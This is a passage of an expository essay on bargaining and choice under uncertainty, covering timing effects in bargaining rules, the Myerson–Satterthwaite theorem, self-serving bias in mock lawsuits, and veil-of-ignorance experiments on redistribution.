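| Bargaining rule | Results in state S | Results in state T | Average if they wait | Average if they agree first |
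|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 50 and 5 | 5 and 50 | 27.5 each | 50 each |
| Egalitarian: equal gains | 9.1 and 9.1 | 9.1 and 9.1 | 9.1 each | 50 each |
| Utilitarian: largest total | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 50 each | 50 each |

Waiting loses value under the first two rules because each gives something to both laboratories in each state, even though the less productive one uses its time poorly. If they agree before they know the state, the laboratories can balance a bad year in one state against a good year in the other.

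In this example, the laboratories would gain nothing by agreeing early if they could pay each other afterwards. Suppose each result were worth one unit of money to whoever obtained it. In state S, the first laboratory would buy all the observing time for 50 units, and both would be as well off as if they had agreed beforehand. The gain therefore depends on something preventing such payments, such as a rule against selling telescope time.

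### Rules that give nobody a reason to wait

The utilitarian rule makes the same recommendation before and after the laboratories know the state. The first theorem in Myerson (1981), *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that a linear rule that never passes over an option better for everyone must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. A rule is linear if the choice it makes under uncertainty equals the average of the choices it would make once the uncertainty was resolved. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, later worked out exactly which rules qualify when there are two parties.

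Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that nobody does worse by choosing early. It also requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet all of these conditions. In the telescope example, delay loses none of the results under the utilitarian rule but more than four-fifths of them under the egalitarian one.

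The Nash rule is not on Myerson's list, and it can divide the parties over when to settle. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, the laboratories can split 100 results freely. In the other, bad weather leaves only one sensible plan, which gives 60 results to the first laboratory and 10 to the second. If they wait, the Nash rule gives them 50 each in the first state and 60 and 10 in the second, for averages of 55 and 30. If they apply the rule beforehand, each gets an average of 42.5, so the first laboratory wants to wait and the second wants to sign early.

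A utilitarian rule avoids such disputes, but the parties must first agree on how to compare their utilities. If they counted each of the second laboratory's results as worth 20 of the first's, the second would get the telescope in both states. When three parties bargain in pairs, the rates they use to compare utilities must also be consistent, like the exchange rates between pounds, dollars and euros. Otherwise a different set of deals could make all three better off.

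*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) studies a rule that sets the rate automatically, by measuring each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could get. In the original telescope example, this rule gives both laboratories 50 results if it is applied before the state is known. It doesn't single out any division of the observing time if it is applied afterwards, because every division produces the same total of proportional gains.

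Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, designed a bargaining rule under which the parties always prefer agreeing immediately to waiting. To apply it, one lists the efficient agreements in order, from the best for one party to the best for the other. Each small step along the list takes some utility from one party and gives some to the other, and its size is the square root of the product of the loss and the gain. The solution is the agreement at which the steps from each end add up to the same total.

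In the bad-weather example, the efficient agreements made beforehand range from averages of 80 and 5 to averages of 30 and 55. All the steps between them count equally, so the rule picks the midpoint, 55 and 30. The laboratories would get the same averages by waiting, so neither has a reason to hold out. The rule also gives 50 each in the original example, where waiting would bring only 27.5. Unlike the utilitarian rule, it does not require the parties to compare their utilities.

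The Perles–Maschler rule works only for two parties, however. Perles showed in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) that no rule can satisfy the same conditions even for three. Calvo and Gutiérrez proposed an extension to larger groups in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games* (1994), but because of Perles's result, any extension must give up at least one of the original conditions. Thomson notes in the survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) that the rule has played no role in recent work.

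## Bargaining before the parties hold private information

The two laboratories with a telescope gained nothing from an early agreement if they could pay each other afterwards and each knew what the observing time was worth to the other. If neither knows, each has a reason to misstate how much it values the time to get a better price, and some good deals fail. Signing before anyone has private information can avoid this loss, even for parties who are risk-neutral and free to pay each other. The gain is therefore separate from insurance and from the timing effect that Myerson described.

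### A buyer and a seller with secrets

A seller values an object she owns at c, and a buyer values it at v. Each value is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. Trade is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c. This happens half the time, and the gap then averages 1/3, so a procedure that completed every worthwhile trade would yield an average gain of 1/6.

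Suppose the parties use a sealed-bid double auction. Both write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, the object sells at the average of the two. If a seller with a cost of 0.4 honestly asks for 0.4, then against the bids described below, the object sells 52.5% of the time and the seller's expected profit is about 0.046. Asking for 0.517 instead produces a sale only 35% of the time, but at better prices, and the expected profit rises to 0.061. The seller loses almost nothing by exaggerating a little, because the lost sales would barely have covered the cost.

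The buyer has the same reason to bid low. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of c plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two-thirds of v plus 1/12. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They then trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer offers 0.483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. They trade 28% of the time, and the average gain is 9/64, or 84% of what was available.

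### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

More elaborate bargaining would not help. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that 9/64 is the most that any procedure can yield in this example if both parties take part voluntarily. Their general theorem says that no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade, and only those, under the following conditions:

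- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each party knows only its own figure.
- Each figure could fall anywhere within a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both parties are risk-neutral.
- Either party can refuse to take part if, knowing its own figure, it expects to lose.
- Nobody else puts money in.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including haggling over many rounds, because of the revelation principle. A broker could ask both parties for their figures in confidence and then bargain for each exactly as that party would have done. Neither party would gain by lying, because the broker would then bargain for it using the wrong figure. Both may as well be honest, and the outcome is the same as if they had bargained themselves. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which honest reporting is each party's best strategy.

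The broker could get both parties to report honestly by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report would then affect its own price, and every worthwhile trade would go ahead. But the broker would lose v − c whenever they traded, an expected loss of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would achieve this, so in this example an outsider would have to contribute as much as the trade is worth.

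A broker who wants to make a profit reduces trade further. The table compares this case with the others and with a fixed price of 1/2 that each party can accept or reject.

| Procedure | When the object changes hands | Chance of trade | Average total gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | v exceeds c | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Double auction | v exceeds c by 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
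| Fixed price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | v exceeds c by 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083, half of it for the broker | 50% |

The fixed price does fairly well for such a crude rule. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that at most half the possible gains are lost to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

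The theorem does not apply if every possible value exceeds every possible cost, because both parties would always accept any price in between. A fixed price can also be enough when the cost and the value each have only a few possible levels. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

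Risk aversion can also overturn the result. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion allow this even when the parties have very different information. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but a negotiation between two firms or two states lacks that competition.

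### Signing before the draw

Now suppose the buyer and seller negotiate the day before they learn their figures. Each will sign if it expects to gain on average across the figures it might draw, even if the contract would be bad for it under some of them. This relaxes the fourth condition of the theorem. The contract must still give them a reason to report their figures honestly after the draw.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, designed payments that do this without outside money. Their scheme is known as the expected-externality mechanism, because each party's payment depends on the average effect of its report on the others. For the buyer and seller it works as follows:

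1. The buyer reports a value r and the seller reports a cost s. The object changes hands if r is higher than s.
2. The buyer pays the seller r²/2. This is the average cost that the buyer's report imposes on the seller, who gives up the object with probability r, at a cost that then averages r/2.
3. The buyer also pays the seller (1 − s²)/2. This is the average benefit that the seller's report gives the buyer, who gets the object with probability 1 − s and then values it at (1 + s)/2 on average.
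4. The seller pays the buyer a flat 1/4. The original formula has no such fee, but it splits the gains equally and does not affect anyone's incentives.

In total, the buyer pays 1/4 + (r² − s²)/2, whether or not the object changes hands. The buyer controls only r. With a true value of 0.6 and an honest seller, the part of the buyer's expected payoff that depends on r is 0.6r − r²/2. This part is 0.18 if the buyer reports honestly and 0.16 if the buyer reports 0.4 or 0.8. The seller has a similar incentive to report honestly, so every worthwhile trade goes ahead. Before the draw, each party expects a gain of 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 0.070 from the double auction, so both should sign.

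After the draw, some of them will wish they hadn't. A buyer with value v now expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for any value below about 0.41. A buyer who draws 0 has no use for the object and still expects to pay 1/12. Sellers with costs above about 0.59 are in the same position. In 65% of draws, at least one party would leave if it could do so for free, so the contract has to bind them both. (The worst-placed buyer and the worst-placed seller together expect to lose 1/6, which is exactly the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite found would be needed to keep everyone willing.)

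Under the mechanism, honesty is a party's best strategy only if it expects the others to be honest. The simple formula also requires that a party's figure reveal nothing about anyone else's. Two firms racing to develop the same technology could easily fail this condition, since good results in one laboratory may suggest that the problem is easy for both. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the condition very restrictive, and they prove that a weaker one is enough when each party has a finite number of possible figures.

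### Efficiency before and after the draw

Whether the double auction is efficient depends on the stage at which one judges it. Holmstrom and Myerson define separate standards of efficiency for the ex ante, interim and ex post stages.

A rule is ex ante efficient if no other rule would raise one party's average payoff, across everything it might learn, without lowering another's. This is the right standard for parties who can sign before they learn their private information. The double auction is not ex ante efficient, because both parties expect a higher payoff under the expected-externality mechanism.

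Interim efficiency treats a buyer who has drawn a value of 0.2 and a buyer who has drawn 0.9 as different people. A rule is interim efficient if no alternative helps one of these possible people without hurting another. This standard suits parties who already know their own values when they start negotiating. Buyers with values below about 0.46 do better in the double auction than in the expected-externality mechanism, so they would block a switch to that mechanism, though all of them would have welcomed it before learning their values.

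An outcome is ex post efficient if, given the figures actually drawn, no other outcome would have been better for both parties. This test does not count the value of insurance. The two farmers pass it even if they never pool their harvests, since nothing is wasted. The double auction fails it whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by less than 1/4.

Holmstrom and Myerson arrive at six concepts by applying each standard twice, first comparing a rule with every conceivable alternative and then only with rules that give people a reason to be honest. The double auction is interim efficient in the second sense. Any rule that gave people a reason to be honest and improved on the auction for some buyers or sellers without hurting others would be acceptable to everyone and yield more than 9/64, which is impossible.

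Informed parties can therefore be stuck with a rule that they would never have chosen beforehand. They may even abandon a rule that is efficient by the standard appropriate to informed parties. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone votes to do so, and they call a rule durable if it can survive such a vote. Proposing a new rule can also give away a party's secret, as the first firm's offer to drop out of the race did. Crawford finds that parties who choose a procedure before they have private information can get the best result that honest reporting allows. If they choose it afterwards, information revealed during negotiation may limit them further, although Crawford describes a way of negotiating that avoids this further loss.

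### Evidence from the laboratory

Few experiments have compared the same choice before and after people receive private information. One that did, at the University of Mannheim, had 150 participants choose a procedure for a group decision rather than bargain over a price. Groups of three had to decide whether to carry out a project. In the basic version, each member stood to gain or lose either €1 or €3, with all four results equally likely. Participants first chose between two decision procedures, and the computer then applied the choice of one randomly selected member.

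Before they knew their own figures, 77% of participants preferred the expected-externality mechanism to dropping the project. In later rounds, when participants saw their figures first, everyone who stood to lose chose to drop the project, while 90% of those who stood to gain still chose the mechanism. The informed rounds always came last, so practice might have affected the results, but it is unlikely to have pushed winners and losers in opposite directions. Under a unanimity rule, a group could usually have adopted the mechanism only in the early rounds, and not always then.

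When the alternative was a coin toss that might force the project through, 87% chose the mechanism even after seeing their figures. Informed parties are much easier to bring into an agreement when staying out is also risky than when it is safe.

The mechanism worked less well than the theory predicts. About 30% of reports were false, and some participants who stood to lose from the project reported that they would gain. In the basic version, groups using the mechanism earned an average of €1.18, when honest reporting would have earned them €1.59. Groups using simple majority voting earned €1.34. Signing early makes people willing to accept a good contract, but they still have to understand it well enough to use it.

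People who lack private information may also choose to acquire it. In *Contracting under Incomplete Information and Social Preferences*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2013) had participants play employers, who offered a wage, and workers, who could accept or refuse it. Accepted work earned the employer 100 and cost the worker either 20 or 80, with equal odds. The work was therefore always worth doing, and the two would share an average surplus of 50 if the worker never refused. In one version, workers knew their cost when they received the offer. In another, they did not know it but could pay 6 to find out before answering.

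Once participants had some experience, workers who knew their cost refused 51% of offers, and workers who could choose whether to learn it refused 40%. The average surplus was about the same, at 37 and 35, because half the workers in the second group paid to learn their cost. The information was worth buying because a worker who knew the cost was 80 could turn down a low wage, but it didn't increase what the pair could produce.

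## Self-serving judgment and the moment roles are assigned

Two parties with the same information can still fail to agree because each interprets it in its own favour, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. In an early demonstration, Messick and Sentis asked people to name fair pay for ten hours of work when seven hours had earned $25. People who imagined working the ten hours themselves said $35.24, close to the same hourly rate, while those who imagined someone else working them said $30.29.

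Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, looked for the same bias in bargaining. They had 21 pairs of business students negotiate a wage, one student for a union and the other for management. On average, the union side thought $10.61 an hour was fair and the management side $10.46. Pairs whose figures were further apart had longer strikes, by about 1.4 days for every ten cents of difference.

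If people start to judge in their own favor only once they know which side they are on, even parties with no secrets and no aversion to risk have a reason to discuss terms early. The best-known tests of this idea use a lawsuit.

### The motorcycle case

In an experiment adapted from a real Texas case, a motorcyclist collides with a car and sues the driver for $100,000. The experimenters gave the same 27 pages of evidence to two students, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and told both that the files were identical. A Texas judge had read the file and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know the figure.

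Each student privately predicted the judge's award and wrote down what settlement would be fair. The pair then had six five-minute rounds to settle. Both submitted a sealed figure at the end of each round, and if the figures overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. Pairs who never settled had to accept the judge's award, after each side had spent $25,000 on fees. In one version, students played for real money, at $1 for every $10,000 in the case (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

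Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock published the first results in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993). Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*, report the averages for the 1993 study's 160 students. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award of $38,953, and those playing the driver predicted $24,426. They differed more on what settlement was fair, with averages of $37,028 for the motorcyclists and $19,318 for the drivers.

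Earlier economic models of lawsuits allowed the two sides to make different predictions but treated the differences as random error. Random errors would have cancelled out across so many students, but those playing the motorcyclist guessed too high on average and those playing the driver guessed too low.

A gap of $14,527 between predictions need not prevent a settlement. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the standard rule that a case goes to trial if the plaintiff's expected award exceeds the defendant's estimate by at least their combined legal costs. Under the fees above, a pair with average predictions could save $50,000 by settling in the first round, so many settlements would suit both. By the fifth round they could save only $10,000, which is less than the gap, so no settlement would look better to both than waiting for the judge. Disagreement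 about fairness can stop a deal sooner, because people often accept a loss rather than agree to something they consider unfair.

In the 1993 experiment, pairs whose predictions of the award were further apart were less likely to settle. Bias may not have caused these failures, though, because a stubborn person might both predict a favourable award and bargain hard.

### Learning the role before or after reading

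Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested for a causal link by varying when the students learned their roles. Some knew from the start whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Others read the file, predicted the award and wrote down a fair settlement before they found out.

Students who knew their roles from the start made significantly different predictions depending on their side. Landeo reports that they also settled less often and took longer when they did. Once the analysis accounts for these differences in judgment, the timing of role assignment no longer seems to matter, which suggests that it affects settlement by changing what people believe.

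The other group's predictions were unsurprisingly unbiased, because those students had no side to favour when they made them. Their higher settlement rate is more informative, because by the time they negotiated, they knew as much as the first group and had the same stakes. They had agreed to nothing before learning their roles, but forming a view of the case beforehand still made it easier for them to settle. Insurance cannot explain this effect, because the two farmers benefit from their earlier ignorance only if they sign before the forecast.

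However, the experiment changed two things, because the second group both read the evidence and wrote down an estimate without a role. According to Autor, the design is based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to interpret new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. The results cannot show whether reading the evidence without a role would have been enough without the written estimate.

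### How a role affects judgment

Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of evidence. A student playing the driver might dwell on signs that the motorcyclist was careless and skim the rest. Selective evaluation requires ambiguous evidence, so adding information could widen the parties' disagreement.

To test this, Thompson and Loewenstein had 90 pairs negotiate a salary, with one side representing a teachers' union and the other a school board. Half the pairs received a page of background that a separate group of readers had judged to favour neither side. Of these pairs, 22% settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43% of pairs without the background. Union negotiators who read the background considered a higher salary fair than those who did not, but it did not significantly change the board negotiators' views or make strikes longer.

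After the talks, the experimenters unexpectedly asked participants what they remembered of the background. On average, they recalled 4.2 facts that helped their own side and 3.5 that helped the other. They rated both kinds as equally important, so the bias seemed to come from what they remembered rather than from how they weighed it.

Biased reading appears to explain only part of self-serving judgment. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, Paese and Yonker (2001) varied when negotiators in a simulated wage dispute learned their roles. Judgments of fairness were most biased when people knew their role as they read the file, but a significant bias remained when they learned it only afterwards. Parties who study a problem together before they know their positions may therefore still come to disagree about what is fair once they learn them, particularly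 if they have not written anything down.

The bias may not depend on having something to gain. Engel and Glockner (2012), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, asked people to sketch pleadings in a criminal case as interns for either the prosecutor or the defence. Their judgments remained biased even after they had given up the role. One explanation is that people build a coherent story from the evidence and keep believing it when they no longer have a reason to. If so, a negotiator who changes sides or leaves the firm may be no more neutral than before.

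### The 2019 replication

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was much smaller than in the original.

Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian analysis to measure how far the new data should shift belief between rival hypotheses. It shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis that the timing of roles has no effect. They attribute this to the smaller effect in their tightly controlled laboratory. They still consider the replication successful because the results point in the same direction as before, which seems a generous reading. The two experiments together give some reason to think that early roles make settlement harder, but the size of the 1995 effect is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

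The replication also supports a different mechanism from the one Thompson and Loewenstein found. In its analysis, how participants weighed the legal arguments fully explained the effect of knowing their roles early. The original experiment asked students to rate 16 such arguments only after they had negotiated, so a bitter negotiation could have affected the ratings.

### Parties who already know their roles

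People in a real accident know at once who hit whom, so nobody can hide their roles from them. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) acknowledged this limit of the earlier work in *Creating Convergence* and tried to remove the bias after it had formed. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students from Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their course grades. All knew their roles before reading, and half then had to write down the weaknesses of their own side's case.

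| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Across both groups, the predictions of pairs who settled differed by an average of $6,562, while those of pairs who failed differed by $41,800.

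In an earlier experiment, the same researchers told students about the bias, but this changed neither their predictions nor their chances of settling. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Having to write out the other side's best points seems to work better because it makes people look at evidence they would otherwise neglect.

The difference between 35% and 4% comes from only ten failed negotiations, nine of them among pairs who made no list. The instructions also told students that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, which may have hinted at the result the experimenters wanted. Since Babcock and colleagues did not test the list without this message, they cannot show how much effect the list had on its own.

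Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue a real insider-trading case before classmates who played the judges. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. Most of the students had received their roles less than 40 minutes earlier. Before making their predictions, half the students in two of the classes read a message asking them to answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

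Outside opinions are another possible remedy. Chao and colleagues suggest showing a short version of a case to several hundred online mock jurors and giving both sides the spread of verdicts. They run a company that offers this kind of analysis, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to compare mock jurors with real juries.

Any of these methods could help a firm that is already ahead in a race judge its position more accurately, but that will not always produce a deal. The students could almost always gain by settling, because a trial would cost them $50,000 in fees. The firm with a 99% chance of winning, however, has a sound reason to refuse an equal split, even after listing its weaknesses.

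### From students to firms and states

Professionals also seem to be overoptimistic. Chao and colleagues describe a survey of 481 American litigators, each of whom named a minimum goal for a case that was heading to trial. The median litigator estimated a 70% chance of reaching that goal, but only 56% of the litigators reached theirs. Lawyers partly choose which clients to represent, so this survey cannot separate the effect of a role from the reasons for taking it. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience removes the bias, because a lawyer who does worse than expected can always blame the judge.

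Evidence from outside the courtroom comes from negotiations over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, where school boards and unions compare salaries with those in similar districts but can disagree about which districts are similar. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, researchers wrote to all the state's school board presidents and teachers' union heads, asking each for a list of comparable districts. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report that the answers showed a self-serving bias and that this bias contributed to strikes.

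Nobody assigned these people to their roles at random, and Autor lists several other explanations. A union leader might name well-paid districts as a bargaining tactic without believing they are the best comparison. A third factor, such as a history of bad relations, could produce both one-sided lists and strikes.

Firms and states usually negotiate through specialists, who might see a case more clearly than their clients. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2005) studied this in records of final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer. The data suggest that expert agents helped moderate self-serving bias in the arbitration system's early years. Later, nearly everyone hired an agent, mainly to sway the decision.

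The evidence that the timing of roles affects settlement is much narrower than the evidence for the bias itself. It comes from the 1995 experiment and its replication, both based on the motorcycle case. At the exchange rate Autor describes, a student who never settled lost only $2.50 in fees. Real disputants may have more reason to think carefully, but they also have reputations and precedents to protect, and may have to justify a concession to shareholders or voters. National culture may also matter. *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation* predicts that the bias is more common in individualistic countries such as the United States, where many of these studies took place.

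Students in the motorcycle case also began with no role, whereas two firms in an even race already have their own projects. Each may favour its own project from the first day and be too confident of winning. The experiments are more relevant to questions on which neither firm yet has a side, such as how much of the prize a winner should keep. The firms could write down their answers while the race is even, and either could cite them later if the other changed its mind. No experiment has tested whether such a record would influence a government or a company board once it was ahead.

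## Choosing rules before and after people know who benefits

The motorcycle experiments varied when students learned which side they were on. Other researchers have done the same with the choice of a rule, asking people how to divide money either before or after they learn which share will be theirs. A veil might help a group agree, choose a more equal rule, or choose a rule that produces more in total, and the experiments show that it can have one of these effects without the others.

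### Group discussions about income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 sessions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic design, five students discussed how a small society should distribute its income, knowing that each would then draw a place in it at random and receive the matching payment. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, which is close to Rawls's principle, or to maximise the average. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

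Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the organisers had mistakenly told groups to vote after five minutes. Groups elsewhere could talk for as long as any member wished. Some other groups decided by majority. Of the 81 groups that made a choice under either procedure, 78% chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no minimum, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income.

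Frohlich and Oppenheimer had no comparison groups whose members knew their positions, so the 76 unanimous decisions do not show how much the veil contributed to agreement. Five students with little money at stake and plenty of time might often agree even if they knew their positions. Groups also set different minimum incomes, which averaged the equivalent of about $11,000 a year in North America and almost $20,000 in Poland.

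In 21 groups, participants then worked under a guaranteed minimum income. They earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in difficult texts, and those who earned more than the minimum paid tax to support those who earned less. Of the 105 participants, 68 ranked this rule first before the work began, and 66 did after three rounds of work and tax. Taxpayers were as satisfied with it at the end as at the start. This is encouraging, but participants gave up no money by ranking the rule highly, and they had no chance to vote to remove the tax.

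### Gains that harm nobody

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so it ought to be the easiest kind of change to agree on. *In search of unanimously preferred income distributions* (Cetre, Lobeck and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 320 participants chose between pairs of bonus schemes for groups of five. They first chose without knowing their rank in the group, then chose again for most of the pairs after learning it. One pair offered the first scheme below or the second, and another offered the first or the third.

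| Rank | More equal scheme | Less equal, larger total | Less equal, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Second | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Third | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Fourth | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Fifth | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 3,300 | 3,800 | 3,300 |

When the less equal scheme was a Pareto improvement, at least 95% of participants chose it behind the veil. Once they knew their ranks, about 23% of those whose own bonus was the same either way rejected it. Their rejection took money from those above them and gave nothing to those below.

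A minority of that size can often block agreement if everyone must consent. In the example above, the bottom three members have nothing to gain. If each has a 23% chance of objecting, independently of the others, at least one will object 54% of the time. Behind the veil, with 95% support, a group of five would face an objection at most 23% of the time.

Not knowing their rank led participants to agree on the scheme with the larger total, but they remained divided when both schemes had the same total. In that case, 63% of choices behind the veil were for the more equal scheme and 37% for the other. All participants chose behind the veil first, so some of the later change may come from repeating the exercise.

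An earlier experiment in several countries found a similar pattern. In *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002) found that opposition to Pareto improvements reached 60% in some cases when people knew their positions, compared with 10% overall behind a veil. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the first figure is a maximum and the second an average.

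Group voting doesn't seem to prevent envy. Nautilus describes recent experiments at Linköping University in Sweden in which participants knew their positions throughout. They could split money 40–40 with a stranger or let the stranger have 50. Letting the stranger have more cost them nothing, and in one version it earned them an extra unit, but 57% refused when they decided alone and 68% refused when they voted in a group.

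### More redistribution without more agreement

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to come closer to unanimity when they were unsure of their future positions. Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013) tested this in *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance* with 170 participants in Hamburg, who played in groups of ten for 32 rounds. In each round, every participant had ten units to invest and a randomly drawn productivity that multiplied their investment by 1.2, 3 or 5.

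Before investing, participants chose which of three communities to join. In one, members kept what they earned. In another, they divided their total earnings equally, and in the third, in proportion to what each had invested. When they chose, some participants knew their own productivity, some knew it was one of two possibilities, and some knew only the odds.

| Information about own productivity | Keep own earnings | Share by investment | Share equally | Chance that two choices match |
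|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67% | 25% | 8% | 52% |
| Partial | 48% | 36% | 16% | 39% |
| None | 35% | 49% | 16% | 39% |

Participants redistributed more when they knew less, as one would expect of people who want insurance, but they agreed most when everyone knew their own productivity. The last column, calculated from the other three, measures agreement as the chance that two choices drawn at random would be the same.

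Gerber and colleagues had predicted that cautious players with no information would all share by investment. They suggest that participants expected their next productivity to resemble their current one, even though each draw was independent. People who wrongly believe they can predict their position will choose as if they knew more about it than they do. Participants also had little reason to compromise, since anyone who disliked a rule could join a different community. They might have converged if they had been required to settle on one rule as a group.

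Equal sharing reduced output. Among participants with no information, those who kept their own earnings invested an average of 9.9 of their ten units, compared with 9.2 for those who shared according to investment and 7.4 for those who shared equally. Equal sharing was therefore the least efficient rule, because every unit invested returned more than one unit.

Impartiality can even increase disagreement. UniDistance, a Swiss university, describes an experiment in which participants had to state their moral views from behind a veil of ignorance. This made their later choices less selfish but more polarised, because some valued equality most and others efficiency, a disagreement that self-interest had partly hidden.

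Easy agreement also does not guarantee a good project. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a committee of two factions that gradually learn which of them a project will benefit. Both must consent, so they approve it only while they are still sufficiently unsure. In many cases, the model predicts that they are more likely to approve a project if everyone's payoff from it is lower.

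### Insurance or concern for others

Someone who chooses equal shares from behind a veil of ignorance may be protecting themselves, or may care about whoever ends up with the least. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives by removing the other person. According to an earlier version of the paper (Hörisch, 2008), 167 students in Mannheim each decided how much of a 12-unit prize a "dictator" should give up to a "receiver", who would get only half of that amount. Giving up eight units therefore left both with four.

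In one version, the students knew they were the dictator. In a second, they had an even chance of being the dictator or the receiver, and another student would take the other role. The last version had the same odds and payoffs, but the other role stayed empty and nobody received its share, so the students' only reason to transfer anything was to insure themselves against being the receiver.

| | Average transfer | Average total for the two roles |
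|---|---|---|
| Role known | 1.61 | 11.2 |
| Role unknown, other role empty | 3.07 | 10.5 |
| Role unknown, another student affected | 3.48 | 10.3 |

Putting students behind the veil raised the average transfer by 1.87 units, and concern about their own risk seems to account for about four-fifths of the increase. The rest of the increase was not statistically significant across the whole sample, but it was for women, whose average transfer rose from 3.69 to 5.00 when another person was involved, while men's hardly changed. Only 14% of students chose full equality behind the veil, compared with 4% when they were insuring only themselves. The veil also lowered the combined payoff, because half of what the dictator gave up was lost in every transfer.

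Others doubt that concern for equality is needed to explain such choices. Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, estimated risk aversion and concern for equality separately and found that risk aversion was enough to explain the choices. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* also reports that most participants who favoured redistribution wanted insurance against bad luck. Their preferences became more extreme as their incomes became more certain, which would make a compromise harder to reach later. If insurance is the main motive, people may be less likely to honour the rule once they know they did not need the insurance.

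### Imagined veils and principles for an AI assistant

People can also imagine a veil of ignorance. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, published in 2019, Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked some participants to consider a dilemma as if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. These participants then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma and were more likely than the others to favour the greater good. This is closer to Harsanyi's prediction than to Rawls's. Someone with an equal chance of being any of six people, five of whom can be saved by sacrificing the sixth, is more likely to survive if the five are saved.

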